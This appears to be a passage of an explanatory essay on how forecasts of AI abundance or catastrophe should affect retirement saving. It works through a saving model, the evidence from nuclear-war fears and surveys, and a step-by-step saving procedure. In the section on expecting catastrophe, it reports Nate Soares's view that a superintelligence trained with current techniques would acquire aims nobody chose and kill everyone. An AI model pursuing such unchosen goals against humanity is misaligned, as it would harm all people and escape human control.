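These reasons can add up. A woman who gives shared abundance a 50 percent chance, and who expects a dollar in old age to do her a fifth less good, would save 21, less than half what she would have saved otherwise. Someone could accept much of what Musk predicts and halve their saving, but still think saving is far from pointless.

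### Expecting catastrophe

Nate Soares has stopped saving for the opposite reason from Musk's. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) quotes a podcast interview in which he called himself "an AI kills all humans guy". He argues that current techniques would give a superintelligence aims that nobody chose, and that it would almost certainly kill everyone. He thinks this will probably happen within ten years, but he doesn't consider it inevitable and says he does everything he can to prevent it.

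He is a less extreme example than the headlines suggest. The account he hasn't paid into is the one he opened at Google, which he left in 2014, and people can't normally contribute to a former employer's plan. He still has the money in it. But he also said plainly that he isn't currently saving for retirement.

In the model, extinction has the same effect on saving as shared abundance, because savings add nothing in either case. A 60 percent chance of extinction would therefore reduce the woman's saving, but not to near zero. It would fall from 45 to 21 with γ at 1, and from 32.5 to about 25 with γ at 3.

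Soares could defend saving nothing by arguing that his forecast covers only ten years and the danger may continue after that. If humanity faced a 50 percent risk in each of three decades, its chance of surviving all three would be one in eight, and the woman with a γ of 1 would save only about 2. But the risk might fall sharply if people who survived the first decade had learned to control AI.

The other defence, held by some people who expect superintelligence soon, is that it will bring either catastrophe or abundance, and that money won't help in either case. Someone who gives each outcome a 45 percent chance is at 90 percent in the table. That person should save nothing if γ is 1, but 15 if γ is 3, which is nearly half the full amount. The remaining 10 percent includes owner-only abundance and a long delay, the futures in which savings would help most.

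Another LessWrong user, Ustice, made a similar point in reply to Annapurna. Ustice wrote that even someone who sees an 80 percent chance of being dead in two years needs a plan for the other 20 percent, because in that case they have their whole life ahead of them. In the model, it is still best to save something at 80 percent, but the amount could be modest. The best saving is 8 when γ is 1 and 20 when γ is 3.

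People who fear catastrophe may also want money before it comes. A comment in the online discussion *Rational retirement plans* suggests that people who expect superintelligence soon can justify saving less for retirement, though they should probably still save something. It also suggests that a large reserve would let someone leave their job to work on AI safety, which is a reason to keep savings easy to reach. Soares already works on AI safety, so this reason would not persuade him.

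Copying Soares would be costly for anyone who turned out to need a pension. Tiarsmith (2026), in *Former Google Engineer Says He Stopped Saving For Retirement*, estimates that a worker earning $80,000 could lose roughly $50,000 over a decade in employer contributions and the growth on them. Tiarsmith considers Soares's reasoning consistent and objects only that the odds are his own estimate. The objection is fair, but putting the odds at zero would also be a personal judgement.

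The argument that savings can be spent later fails if a catastrophe kills everyone, so a person who takes that danger seriously has a reason to spend more on enjoying life now.

### Whether such beliefs change what people do

The closest historical evidence concerns nuclear war. As the previous section described, Bruce Russett and Joel Slemrod found in *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* that people who feared war more were less likely to be saving. These people were also less likely to have increased their saving or to plan to save more. The pattern remained after Russett and Slemrod controlled for many demographic, economic and psychological differences, so it did not arise simply because poor or anxious people worried more and saved less.

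Their result fits other evidence that people save less in periods and countries where fear of war is greater. The share of Americans who saw at least an even chance of a world war within ten years fell during the 1980s, from 52 percent to 29 percent in 1989. Comparisons of whole countries or decades are weak evidence, though, because tax rules, pensions and interest rates differ too.

People also seem to save according to how long they expect to live. In *YOLO*, Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle (2019) found that young people underestimate their chances of survival and old people overestimate theirs. An earlier version of the paper gives the examples of a 28-year-old man who has a 99.4 percent chance of living another five years but believes it is 92.8 percent, and a 68-year-old who has a 71.4 percent chance of living another ten years but believes it is 82.4 percent.

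When Heimer and colleagues put these mistaken beliefs into a standard model of lifetime saving, young people saved 26 percent less than they would with correct beliefs, and retirees spent their savings 27 percent more slowly. The mistaken beliefs also made the model match people's actual spending much better. These figures come from the model, but the survey data are consistent with them, since people's beliefs about survival were correlated with how much they saved.

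The young man in the example believes he has about a 7 percent chance of dying within five years, twelve times his actual risk. A 50 percent risk of extinction over ten years, spread evenly, is about 29 percent over five. If believing in a 7 percent risk is enough to affect saving, someone who sincerely believed in a 29 percent risk would probably save much less.

Heimer and colleagues think people misjudge their chances of survival because they give too much weight to the causes of death that come to mind most easily. AI could become such a cause for people who read about it every day. Their fear may still be justified, but this is a reason to write down their estimate of the odds when they feel calm, before changing a pension plan.

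Some believers hold on to a prediction even when it costs them money. Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2016), in *The economics of faith*, studied members of a religious group who expected the world to end on 21 May 2011. They offered the members different sums of money payable before or after that date. Changing the sums did not shift the members' beliefs, which suggests that the members meant what they said. The study is poor evidence about most workers, whose views on AI are less definite and not tied to a religious community.

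Recent surveys about AI and retirement mostly measure worry. *Gen Z is already the most anxious generation about AI* (Fore, 2026) reports on a survey by the retirement company TIAA. In that survey, 51 percent of Gen Z (born from about 1997) believed AI was threatening their ability to save for retirement, compared with 40 percent of all respondents. Among the youngest workers, 42 percent were extremely or very concerned that AI could disrupt their career or reduce their earnings, compared with 28 percent of Gen X and baby boomers.

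Cohen (2026) reports a survey with a similar result in *Younger Americans fear AI's retirement impact, Thrivent finds*. Nearly half of Americans doubted they would ever be able to retire fully, and younger people were particularly afraid that AI would take jobs.

These people fear that AI will leave them with too little money to save, whereas Musk says they won't need to. Their fear could have the opposite effect from his claim and lead them to save more now, because someone who expects to lose their job in 2032 has a strong motive to save while they are still paid.

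Reassuring survey figures probably overstate how much earlier Gen Z starts building wealth than older generations. Cameron's *Why Gen Z’s wealth-building future could be threatened by AI* cites a U.S. Bank survey of 5,000 adults in which Gen Z had started at an average age of 19, compared with 25 for millennials and 29 for Gen X. The oldest members of Gen Z are only about 29, so their average can't yet include people who start at 35.

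There is also no sign that people in general are saving less. Knowledge at Wharton discusses data from Fidelity, which runs workplace pension plans, showing record rates of retirement saving. But automatic enrolment could hide a change in attitude, because people keep contributing until they opt out.

No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure well whether people save less because they expect abundance or catastrophe, so nobody knows how many have followed Musk's advice. A good survey would ask people how likely they think each outcome is and compare their answers with how much those same people contribute to their savings over several years.

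### A procedure for deciding

The following steps suit an American worker who thinks Musk might be right. They put first what makes sense under almost any forecast.

1. Build an emergency fund of three to six months' spending in an ordinary savings account. A person who spends $3,000 a month needs $9,000 to $18,000. The higher figure makes sense for anyone whose job AI could take, since others with the same skills may be looking for work at the same time.

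2. Take the full employer match, if the plan lets the worker keep it, and pay off expensive debt such as credit cards. Someone without an emergency fund can do both at once by splitting what they have, because a match is usually worth more than the interest on a savings account.

3. Write down the probabilities. The useful questions are how likely it is that abundance will come before the money is needed, how likely it is, if so, that a person without assets will get a share, and how likely it is, given both, that housing and care will be affordable. Multiplying the answers gives p. Anyone who takes the risk of extinction seriously should add the chance of that before retirement.

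4. Decide how much to save. Someone who answers 40, 50 and 70 percent has a p of 14 percent. In the version of the model with a 40-year career, that lowers the best yearly saving from 27 to 23 with γ at 1, or from 16 to 15 with γ at 3. Most people who go through this exercise honestly will find that their forecast changes the amount less than they expected.

5. Spread the savings over assets that do well in different futures. A cheap fund of shares from many countries provides a claim on profits if owners gain most. Inflation-linked bonds suit a future that looks like the present, and a paid-off home protects against high rents.

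6. Repeat steps 3 and 4 once a year, and at no other time unless pay, health or the law changes.

A person's age affects the third step more than any of their beliefs about AI. A man who plans to retire in 2033 has to consider the next seven years, and his answer to the first question should probably be close to zero. For a woman who will retire in 2063, the answer could reasonably be high. She also has more time to change her mind, so she can save at a somewhat lower rate now if she will actually review that rate later.

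The choice of account can keep open the option of spending savings early. People can withdraw their contributions to a Roth IRA, a retirement account funded with taxed income, at any age without tax or a penalty. The growth has to stay in longer to get the same treatment. Someone who suspects they will want the money at 45 therefore gives up little by using a Roth IRA instead of an ordinary investment account.

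Savings are also safer when they don't depend on the same thing as a worker's pay. An engineer at an AI company who holds her savings in its shares could lose both at once. For an accountant who fears that AI will replace him, shares may be partial insurance, because companies that save on accountants could become more profitable. A fund that holds thousands of companies is safer than a few AI shares, since he doesn't have to guess which companies will keep the profits.

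Some developments would be good reasons to raise p, but news that AI has solved another famous mathematical problem is a weak one. It is evidence of how capable AI is, but it barely helps predict who will get the gains or what a flat will cost.

| Sign | What it would show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Output per person grows 7 percent a year or more for several years | Abundance may come in time | A rebound from a recession can look similar for a year or two |
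| Robots wash, dress and lift people in ordinary care homes without supervision | Physical work is no longer holding growth back, and care may become cheaper | Demonstrations and pilot schemes prove little |
| Congress pays every older person a good income from taxes on profits, and keeps paying through a recession and a change of government | People get a share without owning anything | A first cheque before an election isn't a lasting promise |
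| Rents and care fees fall, compared with pensions, where the saver wants to live | What the saver needs is becoming cheap | National averages can hide expensive towns |

One sign alone would justify only a small change in how much to save. Fast growth alone is consistent with abundance that reaches only owners, in which case savings matter more than ever. If the government starts a payment without fast growth, it may not be able to afford to continue it.

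When a sign does appear, a saver can often estimate its value in dollars. If a new law entitled her to $20,000 a year for life from age 67, and she planned to spend 4 percent of her savings a year, she would need about $500,000 less in savings. If she feared that a later Congress would halve the payment, she could count on only $10,000 a year and lower her target by $250,000 instead.
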